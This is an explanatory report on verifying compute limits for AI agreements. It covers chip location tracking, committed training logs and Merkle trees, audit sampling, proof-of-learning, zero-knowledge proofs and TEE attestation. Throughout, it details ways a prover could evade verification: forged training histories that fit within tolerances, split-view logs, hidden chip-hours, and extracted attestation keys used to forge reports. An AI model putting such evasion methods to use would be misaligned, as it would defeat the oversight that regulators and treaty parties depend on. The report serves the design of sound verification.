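Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved the bill's inclusion in the final defence bill on 3 December. The chairman was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. People familiar with the talks said the bill had changed little. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and its final text was not yet public.

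### What Fleet Intelligence adds

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, before Congress acted, and let customers choose whether to install it. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. The requirement of 30 November removes that choice for some cloud providers outside the United States. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

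TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as an open-source program on the customer's server that sends operating data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It supports three generations of chips but includes cryptographic attestation only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Data from the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, are therefore only as trustworthy as the server that sends them. Nvidia has not said how it will establish location during audits, so it is unclear whether the tool uses signal delay. The requirement to use the tool will also not apply to a buyer who got chips through a smuggler and never agreed to Nvidia's terms.

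### What happens when a chip doesn't answer

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March comes closest to a rule for unresponsive chips. Commerce's final rule would have to require covered companies to inform the Bureau of Industry and Security, the department's export control agency, whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. That wording covers chips that do not respond and chips that respond too slowly to be located. The rule would also have to allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. In the hypothetical cluster, a covered company could use that time to look for a broken switch before it had to report the 110 chips.

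Under the June version, the rule "may" include this duty, so Commerce could leave it out. Neither version's reporting clause treats a missing reply as proof of diversion or specifies what the agency must do with a report. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer, describes the bill more loosely, as requiring chipmakers to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. A company might receive no reply and suspect nothing, so the wording determines whether the government hears about most chips that don't reply.

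TechRadar found no published enforcement procedure from Nvidia or penalty for providers that fail to comply, and Nvidia's software cannot disable a chip. Under CSET's approach, a missing reply could prompt a physical inspection, which helps only if the inspectors know where to go and can get in.

Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips and make each chip verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Operators would then have a strong reason to keep their chips responding. But if the chips had to repeat the check regularly, a network fault could also stop a compliant operator's chips.

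## Committed records, secure logs and random audits

Daily proof of a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is training. Most proposals for finding that out have the prover keep detailed records of each run, give the verifier hashes of those records during the run, and later reveal a random selection of the records. By the time the prover learns which records the verifier wants to see, it can no longer change them without detection.

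### Snapshots of the weights

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out the design that much later research builds on. (Chinchilla was a language model that took about 6 × 10^23 operations to train.) A large model's weights don't fit into one chip's memory, so each chip holds only part of them, and that part changes with every training step. At random moments the chip's firmware would pause the chip, copy its part of the weights to the prover's own storage and compute a hash of the copy. The hash would either stay on the chip, in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the verifier trusts, in which case the chip would wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work. The moments have to be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load innocent weights just before each snapshot.

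A snapshot can serve as a fingerprint of the run because its values depend on the starting weights, the data, the order of the data and the training settings. For every snapshot, the prover would have to supply a matching history that contains all of these, plus full sets of weights saved along the way. The prover would at first hand over only hashes of these files, and would open the files later in a data centre that both sides trust. There the verifier could try to confirm the history by rerunning parts of it, which is itself difficult. If the verifier confirmed the history, it could then check whether the run had obeyed the rules.

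Shavit adds two rules that make a false history harder to fabricate. One requires the prover to commit to the settings and data before training starts. At that point it doesn't know which weights the run will produce or when the firmware will copy them, so it can't choose a false history that leads to the right snapshot. This rule does not fit training in which the model generates its own data as it learns, a method developers now use widely.

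The other rule requires every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed number, so that the verifier can reproduce them. This rule would have exposed the September log in the hypothetical case, where the prover split one run into three by starting each from the previous one's weights. Taken literally, it would also forbid ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. An agreement could instead let the prover identify the earlier run that a new run continues, and count the earlier run's operations toward the ceiling.

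Later designs keep the commitments but change where they come from. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor, fitted next to the AI chip, that could save the memory snapshots itself. In 2024 they thought that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, extend the approach from training to inference (running a finished model). They treat on-chip records as only one of six layers of evidence, alongside external sensors and human sources such as whistleblowers. They wrote that many of the technical parts still had to be built or stress-tested.

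### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A prover with thousands of records needs a way to commit to all of them and to their order. Suppose the log of run 7, the six-day run in the imaginary logbook, has four entries. The first contains the settings and data, and the other three contain the weights after two, four and six days.

In a hash chain, each link combines the previous link with the next entry:

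L1 = hash(entry 1)
L2 = hash(L1, entry 2)
L3 = hash(L2, entry 3)
L4 = hash(L3, entry 4)

The prover sends the verifier each link as soon as it exists. The verifier can later recompute the chain from the entries and compare it with the links the prover sent.

| What the prover does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Alters entry 2 | L2, L3 and L4 all come out different |
| Inserts an entry between 2 and 3 | Every link from L3 on comes out different |
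| Deletes entry 2 | Every link from L2 on comes out different |
| Deletes entry 4, the newest | A shorter chain that is valid in itself; only a verifier who already holds L4 can tell |
| Shows somebody else a different log | Nothing, until the two recipients compare links |

This depends on when the verifier receives the links. If the prover sends only L4, and only after a dispute has begun, it can rewrite any entry and recompute the whole chain before sending L4.

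A chain is awkward for random audits. To check entry 3 against L4, the verifier needs everything that came after it, and in a log with a million entries that could be most of the log. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by hashing the entries in pairs:

A, B, C, D = the hashes of entries 1, 2, 3 and 4
AB = hash(A, B) and CD = hash(C, D)
root = hash(AB, CD)

The prover commits to the root. When the verifier asks for entry 3, the prover supplies that entry with D and AB. The verifier computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD. If the result equals the committed root, entry 3 was in the log at that position, and the verifier has seen only hashes derived from the other three entries. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes. Each entry needs its own random string, as the logbook line did.

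Like the chain, the tree detects alterations, insertions and deletions. It also allows a quick proof that a log has changed only by adding entries at the end. When run 7's log had two entries, its root was AB. To show that the four-entry log extends the earlier one, the prover supplies CD, and the verifier checks that hashing AB and CD together gives the new root.

### Two versions of one log

A data centre that reports to two inspectorates could give them a split view, showing one a log that includes a training run and the other a log that omits it. Each log would have a valid root and grow properly from day to day, so neither inspectorate could detect the split alone.

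The recipients can guard against this by comparing roots, or independent witnesses can do so for them. A witness receives each new root with the prover's signature, checks that the root extends the last one the witness saw, and adds its own signature. The inspectorates accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed. Witnesses never see the records, so the prover reveals no secrets to them, but they can't tell whether an entry is true. Web browsers already rely on public Merkle-tree logs to help expose falsely issued website certificates.

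The number of witnesses matters if one of them may be dishonest. If two of three witnesses must sign, two conflicting logs need four signatures, so the prover can get both signed by corrupting one witness. If three of four must sign, the two logs need six signatures, so at least two witnesses have to sign both. One corrupt witness is then not enough to get conflicting logs signed, and it cannot stop the log by refusing to sign. Two rival states could each appoint one of the four witnesses and agree on neutral parties for the other two.

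### How many records to check

The verifier can't examine every record of a large data centre, and the prover would not want it to. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 1 per cent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The total number of records hardly affects this, so 300 checks work about as well on ten million records as on a hundred thousand. The verifier needs more checks when a smaller share of the records is false. A 95 per cent chance of finding one takes 29 checks if a tenth of the records are false, 299 if a hundredth are, and 2,995 if a thousandth are.

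Shavit applies the same reasoning to inspecting chips. A sampled chip provides evidence against the prover only if it took part in the forbidden run and saved a snapshot during it. Suppose the data centre with 10,000 chips continues a run past the ceiling for another 10^25 operations within thirty days. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, that takes about 3,860 chips, or 39 per cent of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95 per cent of those chips will hold at least one. This makes p 0.37, and inspecting six random chips gives about a 94 per cent chance of catching the run.

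The example assumes a training run that reaches twice the legal ceiling because only snapshots taken after a run passes the ceiling are incriminating, and a small overshoot leaves few of them. To catch smaller violations, a verifier can set its own threshold at half the legal ceiling.

Shavit estimates that catching a training run of about 10^25 operations with 90 per cent probability would require 232,000 inspections a year if there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked a thousand chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 in 2021.

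The formula makes several assumptions that a prover may try to defeat.

Random auditing assumes that the verifier chooses the sample after the prover has committed to its records. Baker and colleagues consider a scheme in which the prover keeps only the records whose hashes fall in a certain range, to avoid storing sensitive user data. A dishonest prover could make tiny changes to a record until its hash fell outside the range. They prefer that the prover send all the hashes and the verifier pick from them blindly, although a prover that learned which hashes were picked before the work was finished could adjust the remaining work.

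The calculation also assumes that every check of a false record detects it. If the test detects only half of the false records it examines, the effective p is halved. When 1 per cent of records are false, 300 checks then have a 78 per cent chance of detecting at least one, instead of 95 per cent.

Finally, random auditing assumes that the falsehood covers a meaningful share of the records. Baker and colleagues describe a prover who joins genuine pieces of different runs and presents them as one, so that only the joints are false. If the record has 10,000 segments and one bad joint, 300 random checks find it 3 per cent of the time. A better defence is to run a test that needs little compute on every segment, such as a check for a sudden jump in the weights, and more compute-intensive checks on a random few.

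If 1 per cent of a log's entries were false, the log would pass 300 checks only 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that a log that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being honest. Later audits can strengthen the evidence, because the prover has to commit to its records without knowing which tests the verifier will use. Shavit points out that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods either. A verifier can also run better tests on old records for as long as the prover keeps them.

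### Work that was never logged

A log can pass all of these tests and still omit a relevant training run. Baker and colleagues separate the correctness of a declaration from its completeness, a distinction they take from the IAEA. Sampling tests correctness, but it can't reveal a run that the prover never recorded, because the verifier draws only from the prover's records.

On monitored chips, Shavit's snapshots address the problem of unrecorded training, because the firmware makes the record whether or not the prover wants one. But the same chips also run other work, such as climate models, and the firmware can't reliably distinguish training from other jobs. Shavit therefore expected some chips to be exempt at first, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the prover lets the verifier monitor. The firmware also has to be installed throughout, or a prover could run an old version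 without logging and install the new one shortly before an inspection.

Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which are statements signed by the chips that identify the code and data behind a given result. When the prover loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will sit. System software that the prover can't replace then checks this declaration against the code and the movement of data. Checking the output alone isn't enough, since a prover could encode the weights of a forbidden model in a harmless-looking file. The software either completes the checks itself or signs a log for the verifier to test later.

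A prover could still delete an incriminating certificate. The paper lists four ways to find out.

| Method | How it exposes a missing certificate | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip keeps a count of its certificates that can only rise, and signs the current figure when challenged | Storage that the prover can't reset |
| Secure memory | The chip keeps the certificates in working memory and stays switched on; a password that the verifier supplied at start-up shows that it hasn't restarted | Uninterrupted power |
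| Compute accounting | Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job used, and the total must match what the chips supplied | A good count of chips and of the hours they worked |
| Offline licensing | The chip loses some of its functions unless the verifier confirms that it received recent certificates | The prover's consent to a control that can restrict its chips |

A counter is the most direct of these methods. If a chip's counter shows 41 certificates and the prover provides 40, the verifier knows that one is missing and which chip made it, but not whether the missing job was a forbidden run or a five-minute test. Licensing gives a foreign verifier power over the prover's business, so Baker and colleagues suggest a variant in which a few of the prover's own chips grant the licences while the verifier monitors those chips' communications.

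All four methods fail if the prover can switch the certificate software off. One proposed safeguard is another counter that would rise with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. A prover might also connect compliant chips to chips that lack the software and use the latter for unrecorded work. To prevent this, the compliant chips would have to check the chips around them or list them in the certificate.

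### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting can use evidence other than the chips' own reports. Inspectors can count the chips, and electricity meters on the servers can show when the chips were working. In the September example, 10,000 chips could supply 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and the three declared runs account for 4.3 million. The meters would help show whether the chips were idle for the remaining 2.9 million.

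A more careful prover would leave no visible gap. It would declare that its permitted jobs occupied every chip all month, and hide the forbidden work by overstating how long those jobs took. To test this, the verifier works out from the code and the data how many operations the declared jobs required, and converts them into time:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

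Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the job achieves. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent and is often about 50 per cent in training, so the verifier's estimate can be badly wrong.

Suppose the declared jobs, spread over several permitted runs, required 1.3 × 10^25 operations. At 50 per cent utilisation, they would account for all 7.2 million chip-hours. If the prover's engineers actually reached 60 per cent, the jobs took only 6 million. The other 1.2 million chip-hours would be enough for 2.6 × 10^24 hidden operations, about a quarter of a 10^25 ceiling, so the prover could reach the ceiling in four such months. With 100,000 chips, the same ten-point error would leave room for more than twice the ceiling in a single month, so the verifier can tolerate less error when the prover is larger.

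If the verifier assumes 60 per cent to be safe, an honest prover that manages only 50 per cent will have 1.2 million chip-hours it can't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the estimate on what similar jobs have achieved, and helping the prover to reach that level.

A prover can also overstate its work by claiming to have run the same job several times, or by adding code whose results are never used and then not running it. The verifier can look for near-duplicates and useless code, although Baker and colleagues consider useless code harder to detect. It could also compare each job's power use over time with the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a prover could run a job in fewer chip-hours and keep the same pattern.

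None of this covers chips the verifier doesn't know about. For those, Shavit proposes a directory that tracks each chip from the factory to its owner, with random inspections to confirm that the owner still has it. Many chips were sold before anyone kept such a directory.

### When a record does not match its commitment

Suppose the verifier audits run 7, asks for the weights from the end of day four, and gets a file whose hash differs from the committed one. The mismatch proves that the file is not the one the prover committed to.

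A mismatch between a record and its committed hash doesn't prove that anyone falsified the record. One wrong bit in a file of several terabytes causes a mismatch, just as a completely different set of weights does, and so does saving the file in another format or losing the random string used in the commitment. The hash doesn't show how much the two versions differ. It also doesn't show which one is true, because the prover may have committed to a false record and then handed over the real one by mistake.

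If a file doesn't match its committed hash, the prover can resolve the mismatch by finding the right file. Nobody can practically construct a new file to fit an old hash, so a match shows which file the prover committed to. An honest prover can avoid most accidental mismatches by recomputing the hash of every stored file soon after saving it and again at intervals. If the agreement requires those checks, a mismatch during an audit becomes harder to excuse. Losing the file altogether raises a separate question about the prover's duty to preserve evidence.

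The pattern of mismatches also helps, because failing disks should damage records regardless of their content. Five bad files that all come from the week in dispute are therefore more suspicious than five scattered over a year. For ambiguous findings like these, Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification and then investigating more closely, for instance by sampling more records from the suspect facility. The verifier would demand that the prover switch off its clusters during the inquiry only in extreme cases.

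Two conflicting roots for the same log at the same length, both with the prover's valid signature, are stronger evidence, because file damage can't produce a valid signature. Even then, the operator may have restored a server from an old backup and signed new entries in place of ones it had already reported, or somebody may have stolen the signing key. The verifier can test the backup explanation by looking for traces of the restart and, if the prover can still produce the replaced entries, checking whether they give the root it reported earlier.

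## Proofs of training and the ways they have been faked

A record can match its commitment and still describe a run that never took place. The verifier has to test the computation itself to find out whether the declared run produced the declared weights. Researchers have tried repeating part of the training, looking in the model for traces of the declared data, requiring a mathematical proof, and having protected hardware sign a summary of the job.

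### Repeating part of the run

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a model's developer keep enough of its training history for someone else to repeat the training, as evidence in ownership disputes. A thief who steals the finished model doesn't have that history, and they argued that faking one would take at least as much computing as training the model.

Each training step adjusts the model's weights after the model processes one batch of examples. The prover saves the weights every k steps and records which examples it used, their hashes and the training settings. It then encrypts the record for the verifier and signs it.

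The verifier first checks the starting weights. A new run should start from random numbers, and a statistical test can tell whether the recorded weights look random enough. In the experiments, the weights failed this test after an average of seven training steps for one model and one for the other. If a run continues from existing weights, the prover must also supply a proof for those. The prover in the September log split one run into three, so the second and third entries would have needed proofs leading back to the first.

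Next the verifier loads some of the saved weights, repeats the following k steps with the recorded data, and compares its result with the next saved weights. The segment passes if

distance(recomputed weights, recorded weights) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance that the verifier sets in advance. To save work, the verifier repeats only the few largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected a forged history to contain conspicuous jumps.

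They tested the method on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small images. Saving the weights about once per pass through the data was enough, and developers commonly do that anyway. Checking takes less computation than training, but still a lot for large models. Repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10^25 operations would take about 28,000 chip-hours if each chip did 10^15 operations a second, or just under twelve days on 100 chips. The verifier also needs access to the weights and data, hence the earlier proposals for a data centre that both sides trust.

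### Why an honest rerun may not match

The formula needs a tolerance because two honest runs of the same training rarely give identical weights. Chips keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions affects the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.

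A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how the software divides the work, and that order can affect the result. In *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* (2025), multiplying the same two tables of random numbers all at once and then row by row gave results that differed by up to 0.002.

Training magnifies small differences between runs because each step starts from the result of the last one. Jia and colleagues repeated a full ResNet-20 run with the same starting weights, data order and settings. The two final models were about 96 per cent as far apart as models from two independent runs. After a single step, the gap was 0.1 per cent by the same measure, so the verifier has to rerun short segments, each starting from saved weights.

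They also tried a deterministic mode, in which the software uses only operations that should give repeatable results. It reduced the gap after a full ResNet-20 run to 57 per cent, but slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. It didn't reduce the gap for ResNet-50. A mismatch on a rerun may therefore have an innocent cause, especially if the verifier used a different chip or software version.

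### Forgeries that fit inside the tolerance

Zhang and colleagues (2021) published the first forged proofs in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They took a finished model and its training data, constructed a false training history with fewer steps than the real one, and altered training examples to support it.

The following year, the team behind proof of learning examined these forging methods in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They could not get one method to work, and found that Zhang and colleagues had described it without testing it. The other worked on the harder image task only when 100 steps separated the saved weights and the tolerance was 10 per cent. A verifier can block it by requiring the prover to save weights more often. It also needed at least 44 forward passes (runs of the model on a batch without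 any learning) for each step in the forged record, whereas an honest training step takes about as much computation as three. The forger would save computation only if the false history had less than about a fifteenth as many steps as the real one.

Fang and colleagues then produced a forgery that avoids these limits. The forger needed the finished weights, the model's architecture and the verifier's tolerance, but no training data, and did no training. Each recorded update took less computation than one forward pass, compared with about 30 for honest training when the prover saves weights every ten steps. The verifier in this test repeated every update, and the forged record passed with errors far below the tolerance.

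The forgery works because the tolerance limits the difference between the recorded change in the weights and the recomputed one. If both changes are tiny, their difference is tiny too, even if they are unrelated. A stricter tolerance doesn't help, because a forger can make the changes even smaller, while honest runs begin to fail the check. Fang and colleagues suggest that the verifier also compare the direction of the changes. They conclude that nobody can yet design a provably secure check of this kind, because researchers don't understand well enough how numerical noise affects training.

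Another of their forgeries exploited the rule that the verifier checks the largest updates. They made the five largest updates in each pass through the data genuine and invented the rest, so the verifier checked only genuine ones. Selecting updates at random after the prover has committed to its record, as in the audits described earlier, would keep the forger from controlling which ones are checked. It would not stop the tiny-update forgery, in which every update passes.

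These results are worse for AI agreements than for the original setting. Proof of learning was meant to defeat an outsider who has stolen the weights. All of these forgeries need the finished weights, which the prover in a compliance dispute already has. The prover also has less reason to care whether forgery takes less compute than honest training, as long as the false history stays under the compute ceiling.

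Timely commitments, in which the prover sends hashes throughout the run, make forgery harder, and Fang and colleagues call them a promising direction. To forge its history, the prover would have to train the model first on chips the verifier isn't watching, then stage the declared run later.

### Getting the same result twice

Forgery is much harder if the verifier can repeat a computation exactly and reject any difference in the result. In *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* (2025), Cankaya tested dozens of set-ups for running trained models. In nearly all of them, repeating a job with the same settings gave the same result down to the last bit. Changing the settings changed the rounding errors in consistent ways, so the errors acted as a fingerprint of the set-up.

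With identical hardware, a rerun could reveal that the operator had used a different batch size while generating text, another method of compressing the weights, or a version of Nvidia's software with updated libraries. An honest prover that updates its software and forgets to record the new version could therefore fail an exact check. A rerun could not detect some other changes, such as a different batch size while the model read its prompt. Cankaya found that on another type of chip, hardware differences hid the subtler changes, although a rerun could still detect a different algorithm.

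These tests covered inference, not training. Training also requires calculating how to adjust the weights and, in a large run, constant communication among many chips. Jia and colleagues' failure with ResNet-50 shows that fixed settings don't always make training repeatable, although they used 2021 software.

The need for identical hardware is another difficulty, particularly if a dispute arises years later. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced inference exactly by emulating one Nvidia GPU in software on others. The verifier needs complete information about the original set-up, and the job must avoid atomic operations, in which parts of a chip update a shared value in whatever order they finish. (Tee and Happel's chip fingerprints depend on races of this kind.)

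A verifier that has a matching chip may not trust it, because the chip could come from the prover or from a vendor in the prover's country. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use*, Cankaya proposes giving the untrusted chip only the declared inputs and strictly controlling what goes in and out. A separate device on the network compares its output with the one the prover claimed. Since the chip never receives the claimed output, it can't fake a match.

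### Traces of the data

A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a proof of training data based on this effect. The prover declares which data it used and in what order. The verifier measures how well the model predicts samples of those data and checks whether the temporary improvement follows the declared order, without having to repeat the training.

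Liu and Sharma (2026) note in *Training Witnesses* that traces of the declared data in a model don't rule out additional data. In their comparison, the method could not reliably detect sequences the trainer had added without declaring them. This is a serious gap in enforcing a compute limit, because training on undeclared data uses undeclared compute. Finding no trace of the declared data would be more informative, though the test is statistical and a weak trace could be due to chance.

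In Liu and Sharma's own method, a program running alongside the training job records a compact fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the data at every step. It reruns a random 1 per cent of the steps during training and signs each entry into a hash chain. On a model with 2.02 billion weights, split across two GPUs, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

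In the researchers' tests, the method almost always detected data that the trainer had added, removed or swapped, provided the amount was large enough to matter. But an audit that replays a random 1 per cent of the training will usually miss a single false step.

The replays run on the trainer's own machine, so the check is reliable only if the trainer cannot tamper with the program that performs it. The version Liu and Sharma tested relies on obfuscation, which scrambles the program's code and keys to make them hard to extract or change. They call this an engineering assumption. It may be good enough for an academic leaderboard, one of their intended uses, but a state that controls the machine and has a security laboratory would be much harder to defend against.

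### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), the statement is that the prover correctly trained a committed model on a committed dataset. The prover supplies the commitments and the proof. The verifier never sees the weights or the data, and doesn't have to repeat the training or trust a chipmaker.

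To construct the proof, the prover rewrites the training as a huge system of equations over whole numbers. One equation might set an output of a layer equal to the weighted sum of the layer's inputs. Random challenges then test the equations in condensed form, and a prover with a false value has a negligible chance of passing.

The proof covers only what its equations check, so an omitted check would leave room for cheating. It also describes a rounded version of the training, because the equations use whole numbers and the chips don't. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) therefore claims that its proofs rule out swapped data, skipped updates and altered settings only within the tolerances that rounding requires. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that these proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is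 often a trade secret.

Checking a proof typically takes milliseconds to seconds, but producing one is very slow. *zkDL* (2023) called itself the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier.

The largest proofs of actual training steps come from fine-tuning. Low-rank fine-tuning trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged, so there is much less to prove. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), lists the largest fine-tuning proofs as those for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. These took 122 to 249 seconds per step on one GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Another system needed only 17 to 31 seconds on two to four GPUs, but its developers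 didn't report the size of the model. Memory is also a constraint, since proving one step for a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on a single GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

At 249 seconds a step, proving 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would take one GPU about 29 days. If full training had the same thousandfold overhead, a run that takes 10,000 chips twelve days would need about 32 years of proving on the same chips. Nobody has shown that the ratio would hold for full training, where all the weights change.

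A verifier could instead demand proofs for a random sample of steps. At the same speed, one GPU would take about 21 hours to prove 300 steps, the sample size in the earlier audit example. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, proposes sampling from records that the prover has already committed to. It tentatively favors rerunning the samples on computers with no outside connection, but would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they matured enough to become the better choice. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) is more optimistic about such proofs, while Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of the tools that treaties would need most.

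Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by proving less. The prover commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the prover proves how well the model scores on it. For 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover only the main operations, not a complete proof. They call the result a proof of training, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model, on what data or with how much computing, so a model from a forbidden run could pass as easily as one from a permitted run. Such proofs would be more useful for a rule about what finished models can do.

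### Training records signed by protected hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE), such as the confidential virtual machine described earlier, can run the training program and then sign a record of its inputs and outputs. The slides for Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* describe two such systems from Asokan's research group. Laminator (2025) runs on Intel CPUs and handles small classifiers. PAL*M (2026) combines a confidential virtual machine with an Nvidia H100, and the researchers tested it on models of up to 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B).

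The signed record contains hashes of the training data, the settings and the resulting weights, and in PAL*M also the GPU's own attestation. The hashes add to the ordinary CPU report, which identifies the training program but not necessarily the data and settings it was given. PAL*M's fine-tuning record also includes hashes of both the starting and finished models, so a verifier can link successive runs. The verifier checks the signatures and compares the hashes without repeating any of the training.

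Most of the extra time comes from large datasets, which stay on a disk outside the protected environment while the program reads them in pieces. An operator could swap a piece after the program had checked it. PAL*M therefore hashes the examples as the program reads them, and combines the hashes in a way that does not depend on their order. This added 5.7 per cent to the training time, against 0.01 per cent when the dataset fitted in protected memory. Fine-tuning took at most 1.4 per cent longer. Because the combined hash does not record order, a verifier who wants to rerun the job would have to get the order of the examples from somewhere else.

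Different records also have to be linked through their hashes. Developers usually process raw data before training, which changes its hash, so the hash in a certificate for the raw dataset doesn't match the one in the training record. PAL*M adds a signed record of the processing step to link the two. Without that link, a prover could present a genuine certificate for harmless data alongside a genuine record of training on something else.

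A valid record is evidence that an identified program, running in a genuine protected environment, produced these weights from these inputs. This method adds little computation, but unlike zero-knowledge proofs, it depends on the hardware's protections, and researchers have broken protected environments of this kind.

### What a pass or a failure supports

A proof about a declared run doesn't rule out undeclared runs. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tries to verify that no large-scale training took place. It argues that serving finished models to users can naturally be divided into separate compartments but frontier training can't, and proposes protocols to check whether a data centre's work is divided in this way.

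| Method | A pass supports | A failure supports | Largest scale shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of learning | The recorded steps fit the training rules within the tolerance; forgeries have passed | A false record, or different chips, software or settings | ResNet-50, an image classifier |
| Proof of training data | The model shows traces of the declared data; undeclared data may be missing from the list | Some declared data are absent or out of order, subject to statistical error | About 100 million parameters, in Liu and Sharma's comparison |
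| Signed record with random replay | Few or no undeclared updates in the recorded run, if nobody tampered with the checking program | A false or damaged record, or a replay that didn't reproduce the step | 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training steps | The committed data and settings produced the committed result, within rounding | The claim remains unproved; the cause may be a software error | Single fine-tuning steps, 13 billion parameters |
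| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's score | The committed model reaches the stated score on the auditor's text | The claimed score remains unproved | Main operations only, 13 billion parameters |
| Record signed by a TEE | The identified program turned the listed inputs into the listed weights, if the hardware's keys are secure | A wrong hash points to different inputs or outputs; a bad signature leaves the record without support | Up to 8 billion parameters with an H100 |

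## Documented breaks of trusted execution environments

A training record signed inside a TEE is good evidence only as long as nobody can forge one that passes the same checks. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published at least six attacks that let them forge validly signed reports from the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors. These attacks broke the CPU's attestation, which identifies the software that directs the GPUs. None of them extracted the attestation key from an Nvidia GPU.

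Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes how brief access to a server's memory modules was enough to forge AMD attestation reports. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), two later attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, used devices fitted to the memory of older Intel servers to break SGX, Intel's technology for protecting single programs.

### Breaks that need access to the machine

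A server keeps most of its working data on plug-in memory modules, and a TEE encrypts whatever it writes there. An interposer is a small board that fits between a module and its socket and can record or disturb the traffic.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) carried out the *TEE.fail* attack with an interposer they built from second-hand parts for under $1,000. They consider it within reach of hobbyists, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The interposer captures only encrypted data, but the CPUs they attacked encrypt the same data to the same string every time, and they recovered secret keys from the repetitions.

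The keys extracted from Intel machines included the one that Intel certifies for each machine, which is used to certify the keys that sign the machine's reports. Anyone who has it can use any computer to forge a signed report about a confidential virtual machine that doesn't exist. The key came from a fully updated machine, so the forged reports could pass with Intel's best status, UpToDate. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes one forged report that verified as UpToDate although its measurements were nonsense. A verifier who compared those measurements with reference values would have rejected the report, but a serious forger would copy the reference values into it.

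On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the researchers extracted the signing key of a program inside a confidential virtual machine. They did not extract the key that signs AMD's attestation reports, so it doesn't follow that those reports can be forged. An attacker might still be able to forge a training log if the program that keeps the log signs its entries with a key held in the same protected memory.

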